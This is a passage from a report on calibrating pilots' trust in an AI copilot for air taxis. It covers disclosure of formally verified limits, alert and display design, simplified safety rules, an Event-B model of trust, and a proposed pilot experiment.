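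These experiments offer moderate support for disclosure. It can help, especially when the information is specific and appears at the moment of decision, but it often has no effect. Almost all of the evidence comes from people sorting images or answering questions without time pressure. Pilots have more training, which should help them learn a limit, but less time to apply it. Their trust may also change with experience. In *Integrating Cognitive Architectures with Foundation Models*, Thomson and Bastian summarise earlier research as showing that people tend to undertrust AI at first and overtrust it later. A single lesson before the first flight is therefore probably not enough.

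### Turning a limit into something a pilot can use

A model checker may output a formula, a set of transitions or a table of values. Designers can convert this output into several forms that a pilot can use, and these forms require different amounts of work from the pilot.

| Form | Example in an air taxi | What the pilot still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the manual | "Answer GPS warnings within three seconds" | Remember the rule, notice when it applies, and act |
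| Procedure | A checklist item about the unreliable GPS | Follow the checklist at the right time |
| Display | A bar that shows which errors the agent will report | Look at the bar and interpret it |
| Alert | A sound before the error reaches the limit | Respond in time |
| Disabled command | A greyed-out button | Nothing, if the condition for disabling it is correct |

The air-taxi copilot of 2021 already includes such a procedure. When the pilot aborts a landing, a rerouting checklist appears, and the agent uses it to remind the pilot that GPS is unreliable and to give the correct position. The reminder comes when the pilot needs to choose a new landing site, so the pilot doesn't have to remember a warning from earlier in the flight.

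An alert has to come early enough for the pilot to respond, and a cautious limit makes it come even earlier. This can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 flights in 10,000 approach the limit and the alert sounds on all of them, but also on 1% of the others. There will be about 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in eleven will be real. Pilots may then start to ignore the alert, so a cautious limit can cause undertrust.

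Disabling a command is the most reliable way to give the operator the boundary. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest greying out the abort-landing button outside the landing phase, though they don't report building this. The pilot would then not need to learn the limit, recognise it or act on it. But the aircraft uses a sensor that detects weight on the wheels to determine that the landing phase is over. If this sensor reported contact too early, the display would disable the button while the pilot still needed it. Designers could add an override, which would respect the rule that the pilot has the final say. The proof would then have to cover a pilot who aborts at the wrong time, because the display would no longer prevent it.

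The 2025 copilot's display shows a boundary that moves. A map marks the position given by each sensor, so the pilot can see whether the positions differ by the width of a building, a block or half a town. Beside the map, a bar shows what the agent has learned about the pilot's preferences. Ganeriwala and colleagues colour a section red if the agent will give an alert for errors of the size that section represents, and green if it won't.

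This information is valuable because the pilot otherwise can't tell whether a silent agent has detected no error or has learned not to report it. But the colours could easily mislead. With the published preferences for GPS (warnings at level 1 but not at level 2), the bar would be green, red, green and red from the smallest errors to the largest. A pilot who takes green to mean "safe" would think a level 2 error is less serious than a level 1 error, although it is larger. The paper also describes a version of the display in which green means no alert, white means level 1 and red means level 2, with numerical learning scores above the bars. A score such as −1.00 may be useful to an engineer but means very little to a pilot.

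A clearer display would separate error size from the agent's behaviour. The bar could show only the size of the error, and a short message such as "GPS: no warnings at level 2" could show what the agent has learned. Ganeriwala and colleagues list more intuitive displays as future work.

### What a simpler rule leaves out

Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that a pilot will use a simple limit better than a complicated one, but simplifying a boundary has a cost. In an example with invented numbers, the agent warns the pilot when the GPS error reaches 20 metres, and the aircraft must change sensors by the time it reaches 50. If the error grows by g metres per second and the pilot answers after r seconds, the team is safe when

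g × r ≤ 30.

If g and r each range from 0 to 10 and all combinations count equally, about 66% of the combinations are safe. The table compares the exact boundary with three simpler rules.

| Rule | Share of the safe combinations it allows | Does it also allow unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate times delay is at most 30 | 100% | No |
| Always answer within 3 seconds | 45% | No |
| Answer within 3 seconds between tall buildings and within 10 seconds elsewhere | 77% | No, if the error grows by more than 3 metres per second only between tall buildings |
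| Always answer within 5 seconds | 69% | Yes, if the error grows by more than 6 metres per second |

Pilots cannot use the exact rule in the cockpit, because they cannot measure g and multiply it by a reaction time. The rule "Always answer within 3 seconds" is safe and easy to remember, but it excludes more than half of the safe combinations. A pilot who takes six seconds while the error grows by 2 metres per second breaks this rule, even though the error reaches only 32 metres. Pilots who often break a rule without consequences may stop taking it seriously.

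The rule about tall buildings seems the best compromise because it keeps most of the safe combinations and uses a condition that the pilot can see through the window. However, it adds an assumption about the city to the proof, and a radio jammer near an open route could make that assumption false. The five-second rule shows the main danger of simplifying informally. It sounds reasonable and allows more than the strict rule, but it includes cases in which the aircraft fails.

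A simplified rule is safe if every situation it allows lies inside the proved boundary. Engineers can check this by adding the rule to the environment model as an assumption and running the model checker again. They should check the manual's final wording, since someone may have rounded a number or dropped a condition after the original proof. The check doesn't show that pilots will follow the rule.

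### Trust as a formal relation

Some researchers have applied formal verification to trust itself. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, define "actual trust" as a relation between an agent i that trusts, one or more agents j that it trusts, and a task t. Event-B is a formal method in which engineers begin with an abstract model and add details step by step, proving at each step that the new model is consistent with the previous one. The model adds three conditions in this way:

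1. **Ability.** j is able to carry out t.
2. **Knowledge.** i is fully aware of j's abilities.
3. **Commitment.** j has committed itself to carrying out t for i.

Their example is a self-driving delivery vehicle that a customer may trust to deliver 5 kg of groceries but not to pick up a passenger. The example usefully shows that trust shouldn't depend only on past performance, because the battery may be low today, and even a fully charged vehicle may already be committed to another delivery.

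Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah express two properties as invariants, which must remain true after every step. No agent trusts itself with a task, and for every task, each trusting agent has somebody it can trust. The tool Rodin proved automatically that the model's "trust" event preserves both invariants. In the published part of the model, this event only adds trust relations. To represent a vehicle whose battery runs down after the customer has decided to trust it, the model would also need an event that removes a trust relation.

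In an air taxi, i would be the pilot, j the copilot, and t a task such as choosing a position sensor between tall buildings. The ability condition would hold inside the operating boundary. But the knowledge condition only records that the pilot knows the copilot's abilities, and the experiments with people call that into question. Half of the participants in the earlier onboarding study were wrong about the AI's weak areas, so a formal model that listed them as fully aware would have been incorrect. The model also cannot represent overtrust, because it adds a trust relation only when all three conditions hold, but people can trust an agent that meets none of them.

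The relation therefore describes when trust would be justified, and it would suit software agents that must decide whether to hand a task to another agent, since they can check the conditions every time. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a system's trustworthiness, which engineers can assess against standards, from users' trust in it, which the paper deliberately leaves out. By this distinction, the Event-B model mostly concerns trustworthiness, despite its name. The research agenda *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023) argues that formal methods should build on how real users understand trust. This seems right, but it requires data from users, which the Event-B study does not have.

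### No measurements of pilots' trust

None of the copilot studies from 2018 to 2025 reports measuring pilots' trust or testing whether pilots rely on the copilot more appropriately once they know its boundary. In the learning experiments of 2023 and 2025, a script played the pilot, so there was no human whose trust could be measured. Ganeriwala and colleagues cite other researchers' findings that transparency and learned preferences can increase trust. Even if this holds for their copilot, more trust is an improvement only where the pilot previously trusted it too little.

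The researchers already have most of what they need for a proper test, including a flight simulator, a copilot and a way to introduce sensor errors. They could divide pilots into three groups that fly with the same copilot. One group would receive no information about the copilot's limits, another would learn the specific boundary, and the third would hear only that the copilot sometimes makes mistakes. The third group matters because a general warning might make pilots reject more advice, whether right or wrong. Suppose the warning reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 10% but raised rejection of correct advice from 5% to 35%. If the experiment measured only over-reliance, this would look like a success, even though the pilots had merely become more suspicious. If knowing the boundary calibrates trust, the group that learned it should accept less wrong advice without rejecting more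 correct advice.
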